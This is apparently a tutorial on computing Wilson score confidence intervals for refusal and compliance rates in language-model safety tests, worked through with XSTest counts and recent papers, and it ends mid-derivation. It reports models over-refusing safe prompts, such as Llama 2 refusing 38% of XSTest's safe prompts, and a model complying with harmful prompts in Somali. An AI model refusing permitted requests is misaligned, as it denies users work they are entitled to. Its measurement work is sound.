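# Wilson score confidence intervals for refusal and compliance rates on small prompt sets

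## What a refusal or compliance rate on a few hundred prompts estimates

A refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that a language model declines to answer, and a compliance rate is the share of benign prompts that it answers. Evaluators often publish both because a model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate but is useless. Both rates come from a sample, usually of a few dozen to a few hundred prompts, and another sample would have given somewhat different rates. A confidence interval is a range around each rate that reflects this chance variation. The Wilson score interval, which Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927, is a common choice for proportions from small samples, and several recent papers on model refusals report it.

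### From responses to a count

The evaluator collects a set of harmful prompts and a set of benign ones, and sends each prompt to the model once. A judge, who may be a person or another model, labels each response as refused or answered. If k of the n scored prompts have the outcome of interest, the observed rate is k/n.

A model that refuses 188 of 200 harmful prompts and answers 225 of 250 benign ones has an observed refusal rate of 94.0% and an observed compliance rate of 90.0%, which is equivalent to an over-refusal rate of 10.0%. Some evaluations combine the refusal and compliance rates into their harmonic mean, which is low if either rate is low.

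The model is invented, but the set sizes come from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a widely used test. It has 250 safe prompts that look like unsafe ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe prompts and fully answered 229 of the safe ones, or 91.6%.

The count depends on a rule for doubtful responses. Röttger and colleagues labeled each response as full compliance, full refusal, or partial refusal, which mixes the two. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts under its original system prompt and partially refused another 21.6%. Its compliance rate is 40.4% if a partial refusal counts as a refusal and 62.0% if it counts as an answer, a difference far larger than chance would produce on 250 prompts.

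Model judges raise the same problem. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses WildGuard, a classifier that labels refusal and harm separately, and warns that a non-refusal is not necessarily compliance. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the HELM Safety benchmarks, takes graded scores from two model judges and counts a response as a pass only if both gave it full marks. Any such rule can yield a valid count if the evaluator applies it to every response and states it next to the rate.

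### Why the sets are small

Good prompts take work to write or select. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 safe prompts by hand for each of ten types, and two annotators read every response. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, took 200 prompts from two existing collections, keeping only those that qualified as unsafe under a 14-category scheme and balancing most of them across the categories. Sixteen models answered every prompt, which made 3,200 responses to label, and each additional prompt would have added sixteen more.

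*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes the same pressure towards small datasets in specialised benchmarks, which often have tens to hundreds of examples per task. Its most expensive example is a set of 510 annotated legal contracts, estimated to have cost about $2 million.

Testing many conditions reduces n further, because each combination of model and condition (a "cell") has its own rate. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) has 80 prompts in each cell, and *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, has 100 prompts in each language.

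Some studies use larger sets. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) uses 500 harmful prompts, 500 benign prompts, and another 1,000 benign prompts that look harmful. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, 602 from HarmBench and 313 from StrongREJECT, but calculates its compliance rate from the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. *Safety for Whom?* lists 602 prompts for HarmBench, while the HELM Safety version has 400, so a report needs to state n as well as the benchmark's name.

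### The binomial model

*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, describes an evaluation as an experiment whose score is a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity. For a refusal rate that quantity is the true rate p, the probability that the model refuses a prompt of the kind in the set. If p were known, the binomial distribution would give the chance of each possible count:

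P(K = k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

The formula holds under three conditions:

- The number of prompts n is fixed in advance. An evaluator who keeps adding prompts until the rate looks good, or who drops the responses that the judge found unclear, lets the outcomes influence n.
- Every trial has the same probability p of the counted outcome.
- The trials are independent, so that a refusal of one prompt carries no information about the next once p is known. Near-duplicate prompts break this condition.

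Under the binomial model, the count has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)), and the observed rate has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). If the true refusal rate in the running example is exactly 94%, a fresh set of 200 prompts would give 188 refusals only about 12% of the time. In about 95% of such sets, the count would be between 182 and 194, so the observed rate could range from 91% to 97% without any change in the language model.

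The table applies the formula to set sizes from the literature. It gives the standard deviation of the observed rate in percentage points.

| Prompts (n) | Where this size occurs | True rate 94% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, one cell | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| 100 | *SomaliBench Eval*, one language | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| 200 | *You Shouldn't Have Asked*; unsafe prompts of Röttger and colleagues | 1.7 | 3.5 |
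| 250 | Safe prompts of Röttger and colleagues | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 500 | *Faithfulness to Refusal*, harmful prompts | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | *Faithfulness to Refusal*, benign prompts that look harmful | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Halving the sampling error takes four times as many prompts. Whether the error matters depends on the comparison. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave the same biology prompts to 19 models and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Sampling error could not plausibly explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates. But if one model refuses 94% of harmful prompts and another refuses 96%, on 200 prompts each, chance could easily produce the difference.

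### Prompts of unequal difficulty

The assumption that every prompt has the same probability of refusal looks false for any real set. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 XSTest prompts that put violent words in a safe context, such as a video game, but only 3 of the 25 that asked for public information about public figures.

The binomial model still holds when the probability of refusal varies between prompts, provided the prompts are a random draw from a wider population. Let x be the probability that the model refuses a particular prompt, and let p be the average of x over that population. In each trial, a prompt is drawn at random and the model responds to it. Before the draw, the probability of a refusal is p in every trial. If the draws are independent, the number of refusals is binomial however widely x varies.

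The variance of a single outcome is the sum of Var(x) = E[x²] − p², from the choice of prompt, and E[x(1 − x)] = p − E[x²], from the randomness of the response. The E[x²] terms cancel, leaving p(1 − p), which is the variance of a trial with a single fixed probability p. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The choice of prompt contributes 1/12 and the randomness of the response 1/6, for a total of 1/4, the same variance as a fair coin flip.

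Miller describes the population behind a prompt set as a hypothetical, infinite and unseen super-population of questions. In practice, it is the prompts that the set's builders would have kept producing by the same procedure. For XSTest, that means one-sentence English questions of ten chosen types. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, it means prompts deliberately spread across harm categories, regardless of the mix that real users send. A refusal rate of 94% on such a set estimates the rate on more prompts made the same way, not the share of harmful requests that the model refuses in daily use, because nobody sampled those requests.

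XSTest also uses a quota of 25 safe prompts per type instead of drawing prompts at random, which removes some of the variation that the binomial model allows for. Given Llama 2's refusal rates for the ten types, the standard deviation of its overall full-refusal rate is about 2.7 percentage points with the quotas fixed, compared with 3.1 from the binomial formula. The binomial formula therefore modestly overstates the uncertainty here.

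### Confidence intervals and coverage

The binomial formula gives the probability of each count k when the true rate p is known, but an evaluator has one observed count and must estimate p. A confidence interval is a range of candidate values for p that a fixed rule computes from k and n. The nominal level is the intended share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true rate, usually 95%, and coverage is the actual share.

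Coverage at a given true rate can be calculated exactly by adding up the binomial probabilities of all the counts whose intervals contain that rate. With 200 prompts there are 201 possible counts, from 0 to 200, and each gives one interval. If a rule's interval contains 94% for every count from 182 to 194 and for no other, its coverage at a true rate of 94% is about 95%. Coverage usually changes a little with the true rate because counts are whole numbers. A rule with a nominal level of 95% can therefore have coverage well above or below 95%, and statisticians compare interval methods mainly by this difference.

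Many of these rules use a multiplier, z, from the normal distribution, which the binomial resembles when n is large and p is not too near 0 or 1. The multiplier is 1.96 for a 95% interval, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. It is 1.645 for 90% and 2.576 for 99%.

Suppose that a rule for making 95% confidence intervals turns the 188 refusals into an interval from 90% to 97%. Over many uses, about 95% of the intervals the rule produces will contain the true refusal rate, provided all the assumptions behind it hold. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 90% and 97%, which Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list among 25 common misinterpretations in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The true rate is a fixed number, and this particular interval either contains it or does not.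 To attach a probability to this one interval, an evaluator would have to add a prior distribution, which states how plausible each value of p was before the test. The result is then a Bayesian credible interval.

The misreading is common even among researchers and medical professionals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews a Dutch test in which 562 students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference. Other researchers have criticised the test's wording, so the 2% figure should be treated with some caution. But American medical residents and nursing faculty answered differently worded questions correctly only about 12% to 46% of the time. In the example, it is safer to say that true refusal rates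 between 90% and 97% are reasonably compatible with 188 refusals out of 200, if the binomial model holds.

The uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from sampling the questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. With one response per prompt, a binomial interval covers the sum of the two. Many evaluators set the model's temperature, which controls randomness in its output, to zero. A repeat run on the same prompts should then give the same 188 refusals, but the interval gets no narrower, because a different set of 200 prompts would still give a different count. In Miller's example, a temperature of zero makes every x either 0 or 1, so the choice of question accounts for the entire variance of 1/4.

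For the same reason, n should be the number of prompts, not responses. Weidener and colleagues collected five responses to each of 141 prompts, or 705 responses per model, but Miller points out that repeated answers to one question are not independent. *Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports Wilson intervals with n = 30, where all 30 are responses to a single story about an injured user. Those intervals describe how much a model's responses to that story vary and give no information about its responses to other stories.

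Even with n counted correctly, the interval doesn't account for correlation between similar prompts or mistakes by the judge. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that model judges disagree with one another on a substantial fraction of individual responses, so judge mistakes are a real concern.

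## The Wald interval, its failures, and the Wilson interval that replaces it

A confidence interval for a refusal rate can start from one requirement: a candidate true rate belongs in the interval if the observed rate lies within z standard errors of it. With p̂ for the observed rate k/n and p for the candidate, the requirement is

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × standard error

The standard error is the standard deviation of the observed rate, √(p(1 − p)/n). It depends on the true rate p, which the evaluator doesn't know. The Wald interval, which most introductory textbooks teach, uses the observed rate in place of p. The Wilson interval differs only in that it calculates a separate standard error for each candidate value of p, as if that value were the true rate.

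With the observed rate in the standard error, the requirement gives the Wald formula directly:

p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 188 refusals in 200 prompts, the standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06/200), or 1.68 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 3.3 points, so the Wald interval runs from 90.7% to 97.3%. For 225 answers to 250 benign prompts, the interval runs from 86.3% to 93.7%.

The formula is named after a large-sample test by the statistician Abraham Wald, but it is much older. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, trace it to Laplace in 1812. It is easy to remember and compute, and neither of the two intervals above looks wrong. Its faults are easiest to see when the observed rate is close to 0% or 100%, as a well-trained model's refusal rate often is.

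### Zero width and impossible limits

If the model refuses all 200 harmful prompts, p̂ is 1, p̂(1 − p̂) is 0, and the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of Markdown formatting errors in model output, gives the same example with 180 successes out of 180 and rejects the Wald interval partly for this reason. The interval excludes every true rate below 100%, but a model with a true refusal rate of 99.5% would refuse all 200 prompts about 37% of the time.

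The Wald interval has a different fault when a model gives exactly one harmful answer. GPT-4 refused 199 of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, and the Wald interval for that count runs from 98.5% to 100.5%. Evaluators sometimes cut the upper limit to 100%, but the lower limit is still too high. A model with a true refusal rate of 98% would refuse 199 or more of 200 prompts about 9% of the time, so the data hardly rule out 98%, yet the Wald interval excludes it.

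Wald limits often fall outside the range 0% to 100%. The upper limit passes 100% whenever z²p̂/n is greater than 1 − p̂. For a 95% interval on 14 or more prompts, this happens when there are one, two or three non-refusals. By symmetry, one to three refusals give a lower limit below 0%.

### Coverage that jumps

The Wald interval can also miss the true rate too often even when it looks sensible. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated its coverage directly from the binomial distribution, so their figures contain no simulation error. With n = 100, a nominal 95% interval has coverage of 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6%, but only 91.1% if the true rate is 10.7%.

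The Wald interval's coverage jumps as the true rate changes because counts are whole numbers. Six counted outcomes in 100 prompts give an interval with an upper limit of about 10.65%, which contains a true rate of 10.6% but not 10.7%. At either rate, a count of exactly six comes up about 4% of the time, so coverage drops by about 4 percentage points as the true rate rises past the limit.

A larger sample doesn't reliably improve the Wald interval's coverage. For a true rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues found that coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at n = 591, then falls to 79.2% at n = 592. An evaluator could encounter such a low rate when counting harmful answers from a model that almost always refuses. If exactly one of the n responses is harmful, the upper Wald limit is about 2.96/n, which is just above 0.5% at 591 prompts and just below it at 592. A count of one has a probability of about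 15%, so coverage falls by about 15 percentage points when the interval for that count no longer includes the true rate. Coverage then recovers to 94.8% at n = 953 and falls to 85.2% at n = 954.

The Wald interval can also be unreliable when the true rate is near 50%. Brown and colleagues report that its coverage at a true rate of exactly 50% is 95.1% for n = 17, 90.4% for n = 18 and 91.9% for n = 40.

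Coverage also jumps in the running example. With 200 prompts and a true refusal rate of 94.0%, the Wald interval contains the true rate for every count from 180 to 193, and its coverage is 94.9%, very close to the intended 95%. If the true rate is 93.9%, the interval for 193 refusals lies entirely above it, and coverage drops to 91.4%. An evaluator could not know which of these two cases applies.

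Brown and colleagues point out that the coverage of any interval computed from a count, without extra randomisation, oscillates as n and p change. The particular trouble with the Wald interval is that its coverage usually oscillates around too low a level. Agresti and Coull averaged the coverage of the nominal 95% Wald interval over all true rates from 0 to 1, weighted equally, and found means of 92.2% at n = 100, 90.1% at n = 50, 87.5% at n = 30 and 64.1% at n = 5.

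The shortfall is larger at higher confidence levels. Brown and colleagues found that the nominal 99% Wald interval has average coverage of 88.3% at n = 20. Its coverage is below 99% at every possible true rate for every n up to 45.

### Why a minimum count does not repair it

Textbooks usually attach a warning to the Wald formula. Brown and colleagues found several versions of it in a sample of 11 popular texts. The best known is that np and n(1 − p) should both be at least 5, or at least 10 in stricter books. In a refusal test, these are the expected numbers of refusals and non-refusals. The idea is that with enough of each, the binomial distribution is close enough to a normal one.

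An evaluator cannot check this condition directly because p is unknown, so many texts use the observed rate instead and require at least 5 observed refusals and 5 observed non-refusals. Passing this check doesn't establish that the Wald interval has adequate coverage, because coverage is a property of a procedure over all the samples that a true rate might produce, including those that would fail the check. If an evaluator uses the Wald interval when the check passes and another interval when it fails, the coverage of the combined procedure depends on both intervals.

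Even when it holds for the true rate, the condition does not guarantee good coverage. With n = 40 and p = 0.5, both expected counts are 20, far above any textbook minimum, yet coverage is 91.9%. At the 93.9% refusal rate above, 200 prompts give 187.8 expected refusals and 12.2 expected non-refusals, which satisfies the strict version of the rule, but coverage is 91.4%.

Brown and colleagues also proved that larger samples don't remove the problem. For a given minimum expected count of each outcome, they found the worst coverage over all true rates as n grows without limit. When the true rate is near 0 or 1 and the expected count of the rarer outcome is fixed, that count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which stays skewed and discrete as n grows. The limiting worst-case coverage can be no higher than 87.5% if the minimum is 5, 91.3% if it is 7 and 92.6% if it is 10. Requiring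 at least 10 of each outcome is therefore better than requiring 5, but neither rule guarantees that a 95% Wald interval has 95% coverage.

The rule is still in use. *VoLo* (2026), which tests a robot control system, has 42 trials per system and gives a success rate of 0.143 as an example that breaks the rule np̂(1 − p̂) ≥ 5. That rate corresponds to 6 successes in 42 trials, and the product is 5.14, so the example narrowly passes. The paper uses the Wilson interval, which is 6.7% to 27.8% for this example. Someone who followed the rule would have used the Wald interval of 3.7% to 24.9%, whose limits are both about 3 points lower.

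### Deriving the Wilson interval

The Wilson interval goes back to the original requirement and leaves the unknown rate in the standard error:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose a model refuses 188 of 200 prompts, an observed rate of 94%. If the true rate were 90%, the standard error would be 2.12 points. The observed rate is 4 points away, which is 1.89 standard errors, so 90% is inside the Wilson interval. If the true rate were 97%, the standard error would be only 1.21 points. The observed rate is 3 points away, but that is 2.49 standard errors, so 97% is outside the interval.

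The Wald interval instead excludes 90% and includes 97%, because it applies the same standard error of 1.68 points to both. The binomial distribution supports the Wilson interval. A model with a true refusal rate of 90% would refuse 188 or more prompts 3.2% of the time, and one with a true rate of 97% would refuse 188 or fewer 1.8% of the time. A 95% interval allows about 2.5% for each tail, so it should include 90% and exclude 97%. If a developer had promised a refusal rate above 90%, the Wald interval would support the promise, but the Wilson interval would fall just short of establishing it.

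Testing every candidate one at a time would be tedious, and a little algebra avoids it. Both sides of the inequality are positive or zero, so squaring them changes nothing:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n

Expanding both sides and collecting the powers of p gives a quadratic:

(1 + z²/n)p² − (2p̂ + z²/n)p + p̂² ≤ 0

The coefficient of p² is positive, so the left side is a parabola that opens upwards. It is zero or negative exactly between its two roots, and these roots are the limits of the interval. The quadratic formula needs the square root of

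(2p̂ + z²/n)² − 4(1 + z²/n)p̂²

In this expression the two 4p̂² terms cancel, and what remains is 4z²[p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²)]. Taking the square root and dividing by 2(1 + z²/n) gives the limits in rate form:

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Multiplying the top and bottom by n gives the same limits in count form, which is convenient when the evaluator has k and n to hand:

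[ k + z²/2 ± z · √( k(n − k)/n + z²/4 ) ] / (n + z²)

At the 95% level, z² is 3.84. For 188 refusals out of 200, k + z²/2 is 189.92, and n + z² is 203.84. The square root is √(11.28 + 0.96), or 3.50, and 1.96 times that is 6.86. The lower limit is (189.92 − 6.86)/203.84, or 89.8%, and the upper limit is (189.92 + 6.86)/203.84, or 96.5%.

For 225 answers out of 250, the same steps give (226.92 ± 9.49)/253.84, or 85.7% to 93.1%. The table compares these two intervals with their Wald counterparts and also includes three counts from published tests.

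| Count | Observed rate | Wald 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 of 200 refused | 94.0% | 90.7% to 97.3% | 89.8% to 96.5% |
| 225 of 250 answered | 90.0% | 86.3% to 93.7% | 85.7% to 93.1% |
| 199 of 200 refused (GPT-4 on XSTest) | 99.5% | 98.5% to 100.5% | 97.2% to 99.9% |
| 72 of 75 refused (Weidener and colleagues) | 96.0% | 91.6% to 100.4% | 88.9% to 98.6% |
| 6 of 42 succeeded (*VoLo*) | 14.3% | 3.7% to 24.9% | 6.7% to 27.8% |

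In the running example, switching from the Wald to the Wilson interval moves each limit by less than a percentage point, which would change few conclusions. The switch matters more for the other three counts, where the prompt set is small or the rate is close to 0% or 100%.

The 72 refusals came from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on prompts that Weidener and colleagues wrote as controls and expected any well-aligned model to refuse. Their published interval matches the formula to the last digit, but it is probably too narrow because it treats five responses to each of 15 prompts as 75 independent trials.

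### Reading the formula

The midpoint of the Wilson interval is (k + z²/2)/(n + z²). This is the rate that the evaluator would observe after adding z² imaginary prompts to the set, half of them refused and half not. At the 95% level that means about 1.92 extra refusals and 1.92 extra non-refusals. Agresti and Coull write the midpoint as a weighted average:

p̂ · n/(n + z²) + ½ · z²/(n + z²)

The weight on ½ depends only on n and z, and it shrinks as n grows. With 10 trials it is 28%, and with 42 it is 8.4%. With 200 prompts it is 1.9%, which moves the midpoint from the observed 94.0% to 93.2%. With 250 prompts it is 1.5%, which moves the midpoint for the compliance rate from 90.0% to 89.4%.

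The result to report is still the observed rate, 94.0%. The midpoint, 93.2%, is a by-product of solving the quadratic. The observed rate always lies inside the interval, because setting p equal to p̂ makes the left side of the original inequality zero.

In the running example, the Wilson interval extends 4.2 points below the observed refusal rate of 94% but only 2.5 points above it. Each limit is 1.96 standard errors from 94%, with the standard error calculated at that limit: 2.14 points at 89.8% and 1.29 points at 96.5%. The standard error is smaller at the upper limit because a binomial count varies less as the true rate nears 100%. A true rate above the observed one therefore becomes implausible sooner than one the same distance below.

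The interval is balanced again on the odds scale. The observed odds of refusal are 188 to 12, or 15.7 to 1, and the lower and upper limits correspond to odds of 8.8 to 1 and 27.9 to 1. The observed odds are 1.78 times the lower odds, and the upper odds are 1.78 times the observed odds. These two ratios are equal for any count other than 0 or n. The product of the two roots of the quadratic is p̂²/(1 + z²/n), and the corresponding product for non-refusals is (1 − p̂)²/(1 + z²/n). Dividing the first by the second shows that the product of the odds at the two limits is the square of the observed odds.

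Agresti and Coull show that the square of the half-width is z²/(n + z²) times a weighted average of two variances, p̂(1 − p̂) and ¼, with the same weights as the midpoint. The ¼ is the variance of a single trial with a true rate of ½, the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have. Because of this term, the Wilson interval has some width even when every response is the same.

The Wilson interval has better coverage than the Wald interval even though it is often narrower. With 200 prompts, it is narrower for any observed rate between 14.5% and 85.5%. In the running example, it is slightly wider for refusal, at 6.7 points against 6.6, and the two widths for compliance are almost identical.

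*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of low coverage: intervals that are too narrow and intervals that are off-centre on average. The Wald interval has both faults when rates are very close to 0% or 100%. For rates further from these extremes, its main fault is being off-centre. It is symmetric about an observed rate whose distribution is skewed, so it extends too far towards the nearer extreme and not far enough towards 50%.

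The Wilson limits can never fall outside the range from 0 to 1, which follows from the original inequality without solving it. If a candidate p is below 0 or above 1, p(1 − p) is negative. The squared inequality would then require (p̂ − p)² to be no larger than a negative number, which is impossible. The limits therefore never need to be cut back to this range, as Wald limits sometimes do.

The Wilson interval for non-refusals is also the mirror image of the interval for refusals, because replacing p̂ by 1 − p̂ and p by 1 − p leaves both the distance |p̂ − p| and the product p(1 − p) unchanged. The 12 non-refusals in the running example are 6.0% of the harmful prompts, with an interval from 3.5% to 10.2%, which is 100% minus the limits for refusal. Likewise, the over-refusal rate of 10.0% has an interval from 6.9% to 14.3%. The Wald interval has this symmetry too. Neither outcome has a statistical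 advantage, so an evaluator can report whichever suits the reader.

### What the change does for coverage

The table gives the exact coverage of the two nominal 95% intervals for n = 200, the number of harmful prompts in the running example.

| True refusal rate | Wald coverage | Wilson coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| 93.9% | 91.4% | 94.7% |
| 94.0% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 99.0% | 86.5% | 94.8% |
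| 99.5% | 63.2% | 92.0% |

When the true rate is 50%, the Wald and Wilson intervals contain it for exactly the same counts. At 94.0% their coverage is also nearly the same, but only because the Wald interval happens to do well at that particular rate. The gap in coverage becomes serious at 99% and above. With a true rate of 99.5%, 37% of samples contain no harmful answer, and in those samples the Wald interval is the single point 100%, which excludes the true rate.

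The Wilson interval's coverage also falls short of 95% when the true rate is 99.5%. Brown and colleagues describe its coverage as fluctuating acceptably near the nominal level, except for a few narrow, deep dips when p is very near 0 or 1. For very large samples, they calculated that its lowest coverage is 93.6% when the expected counts are at least 5, compared with 87.0% for the Wald interval. When the expected counts are at least 10, the figures are 93.8% and 90.5%. Agresti and Coull found that the Wilson interval's coverage, averaged over all true rates, was 95.1% at n = 100 and 95.5% even at n = 5.

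These averages weight every true rate equally, including rates around 50% that will be rare in safety evaluations. For an evaluator who expects refusal rates above 98%, the bottom of the table is more relevant than the average. The Wilson interval's advantage over the Wald interval is largest there, although its coverage also varies the most.

### Wilson's note of 1927

Wilson (1927) derived the interval in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, a four-page note in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*.

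Wilson was concerned as much with what an interval means as with its formula. Before 1927, according to the entry *Wilson, Edwin Bidwell* in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography (2008), a researcher who had measured a mean length of 129 ± 22 mm might add that the true mean lay between 107 and 151 mm with a probability of about two thirds. Wilson objected that a true value can't have a probable location, and attached the probability to the interval instead. Jerzy Neyman and his school later developed the same idea into a general theory of confidence intervals, but the entry credits Wilson with having it first.

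Statisticians construct the Wilson interval by inverting a test. For each possible true rate, the evaluator uses the standard error at that rate to check whether the observed count would be unusual if the rate were true. The interval contains all the rates for which the count would not be unusual.

The Wilson interval is called a "score interval" because it comes from the score test. The score is the slope of the log-likelihood, or how quickly the log-probability of the observed count changes as p changes. For a binomial count it equals (k − np)/(p(1 − p)). If p is the true rate, the score has mean 0 and standard deviation √(n/(p(1 − p))). Dividing the score by its standard deviation gives (p̂ − p)/√(p(1 − p)/n), and the Wilson interval contains the values of p for which this ratio is between −z and z. The Wald test also divides p̂ − p by a standard error, but calculates that standard error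 at the observed rate p̂, where the likelihood is highest.

### Why evaluators choose it

Several evaluation papers from 2026 explain why they use the Wilson interval, and most cite rates near 0% or 100%. *LatentMD* uses it because such failure rates are common in its data. Weidener and colleagues give the same reason for their refusal rates. So does *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models reason in strategic games. It also cautions about repeated trials that share a prompt. Resampling whole groups of these trials gave intervals for individual models that were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals.

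*Silent Revision* (2026), which measures how often AI developers change their safety frameworks without announcing it, mentions that the Wilson interval always stays between 0 and 1 and that Brown and colleagues recommend it for small n. It reports a rate of 0.86 for Microsoft with an asymmetric interval from 0.65 to 0.95, which extends 21 points below the rate and 9 points above it. Brown and colleagues' recommendation covers samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples, they prefer Agresti and Coull's simpler formula, but note that the Wilson interval gives very similar results. A paper with 200 prompts can therefore cite them to justify avoiding the Wald interval and to support the Wilson interval as a sound choice, but not to claim that the Wilson interval is their first choice at that size.

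The Wilson interval's coverage is approximate, and the approximation is worst when p is near 0 or 1. Some papers slightly overstate its accuracy. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), which tests models that score legal answers, using subsets as small as 47 pairs, says that the interval has "correct coverage" for small n and for p near 0 or 1.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes the Wilson interval for computer-use agents, which may have only a few runs per task, and describes the interval's coverage as near nominal with as few as three runs. With three runs, only four intervals are possible, and summing the binomial probabilities gives coverage from about 83% to 100%, depending on the true success rate. The Wald interval is far worse with three runs because it has zero width whenever they all succeed or all fail. The Wilson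 interval is therefore a reasonable choice, but the paper overstates how close its coverage is to nominal.

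## Rates of 0% and 100%, and sets with no prompts

Perfect refusal scores are common in safety tests. In *SomaliBench Eval*, two open models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, refused all 100 harmful prompts in English. The Wald interval for such a result has zero width. The Wilson interval still has a positive width, which depends only on z and the number of prompts, and its formula simplifies considerably.

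### The limits for a perfect score

Call an answer to a harmful prompt a failure, and suppose that a model has no failures in n prompts. The observed failure rate is 0, so the Wilson interval contains every candidate rate p for which

p² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n

The candidate p = 0 satisfies this because both sides are zero. For a larger p, dividing both sides by p leaves p ≤ z²(1 − p)/n, which rearranges to

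p ≤ z²/(n + z²)

The interval for k = 0 therefore runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²). Swapping the two outcomes gives the interval for k = n, which runs from n/(n + z²) to 1. The table uses the 95% level, where z² is 3.84.

| Prompts (n) | Upper limit for 0 events | Lower limit for n events |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.76% | 34.24% |
| 30 | 11.35% | 88.65% |
| 100 | 3.70% | 96.30% |
| 200 | 1.88% | 98.12% |
| 500 | 0.76% | 99.24% |

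Published intervals match these figures. *SomaliBench Eval* gives 0.96 to 1.00 for its two perfect scores, and Lee and colleagues give 0 to 0.114 for an outcome that never occurred in 30 responses.

The row for two prompts also corresponds to a published result. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that inspects a model's first response and corrects it if it looks like a mistaken refusal or a harmful answer. On 100 safe prompts from XSTest, Llama-3.2-3B initially refused only two. RISA should have asked for a new answer to both, but did so for neither. The paper reports an accuracy of 0.00 with an interval from 0.00 to 0.66, and describes the result as uncertain. With Qwen2.5-3B, RISA chose correctly for 6 of 20 such refusals, or 30%. A method with a true accuracy of 30% would get both cases wrong 49% of the time, so the 0% result is no evidence that RISA works worse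 with Llama.

### What a perfect score can show

If a model refuses all 200 harmful prompts, its true failure rate on prompts made the same way could be as high as 1.88%. To bring the upper limit below a target u, an evaluator needs more than z²(1 − u)/u prompts and no failures. That means 73 prompts for a target of 5%, 381 for 1% and 3,838 for 0.1%. One failure raises the requirement for 1% to 563 prompts. As with any binomial interval, the evaluator has to choose n before the test.

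Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many prompts for an ordinary rate, but only about twice as many when there are no failures, because the upper limit is then nearly proportional to 1/n. A perfect score on a small set can be weaker evidence than an imperfect score on a larger one. Chang and colleagues report that RISA correctly kept Qwen2.5-3B's refusals of harmful prompts in all 69 cases from XSTest and in 144 of 145 from HarmBench. The lower limit is 94.7% for XSTest and 96.2% for HarmBench.

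Two models with the same perfect score may have different true failure rates. The 95% interval for 0 failures in 100 prompts contains both 0.1% and 3%, a 30-fold difference. A model that fails 3% of the time would pass all 100 prompts in about one test out of 20.

A perfect score also doesn't carry over to different prompts. When the evaluators gave Gemma and Llama the same 100 prompts in Somali, Gemma refused 60 and Llama only 7. Most of Llama's other responses were too garbled or irrelevant to classify, and 12 complied with the harmful request. The English interval of 96% to 100% was valid only for English prompts.

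Zero counts from several models can be stronger evidence together than each one is alone. Lee and colleagues sent a story about an injured user to four models through their APIs, and none of the models asked whether the user was safe in any of its 30 responses. They call this behaviour "categorically absent". That claim is too strong for each model separately, because a model that asked 5% of the time would produce 30 responses without the question in about 21% of tests.

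Through the programming interface, the four models asked about safety in none of their 120 responses. Treating these responses as a single sample is cautious because, for a given average rate, 120 zeros are most likely when all four models have the same rate. If the responses are independent, the upper limit for the average rate is then 3.1%. In the companies' voice apps, the models asked about safety in 4 to 22 of 30 responses. The contrast is therefore convincing for this one story, even if the true rate through the programming interface is not exactly zero.

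### The rule of three

The rule of three is a shortcut for the same problem. If an event doesn't occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 3/n. To derive it, find the rate at which a result with no events would have a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

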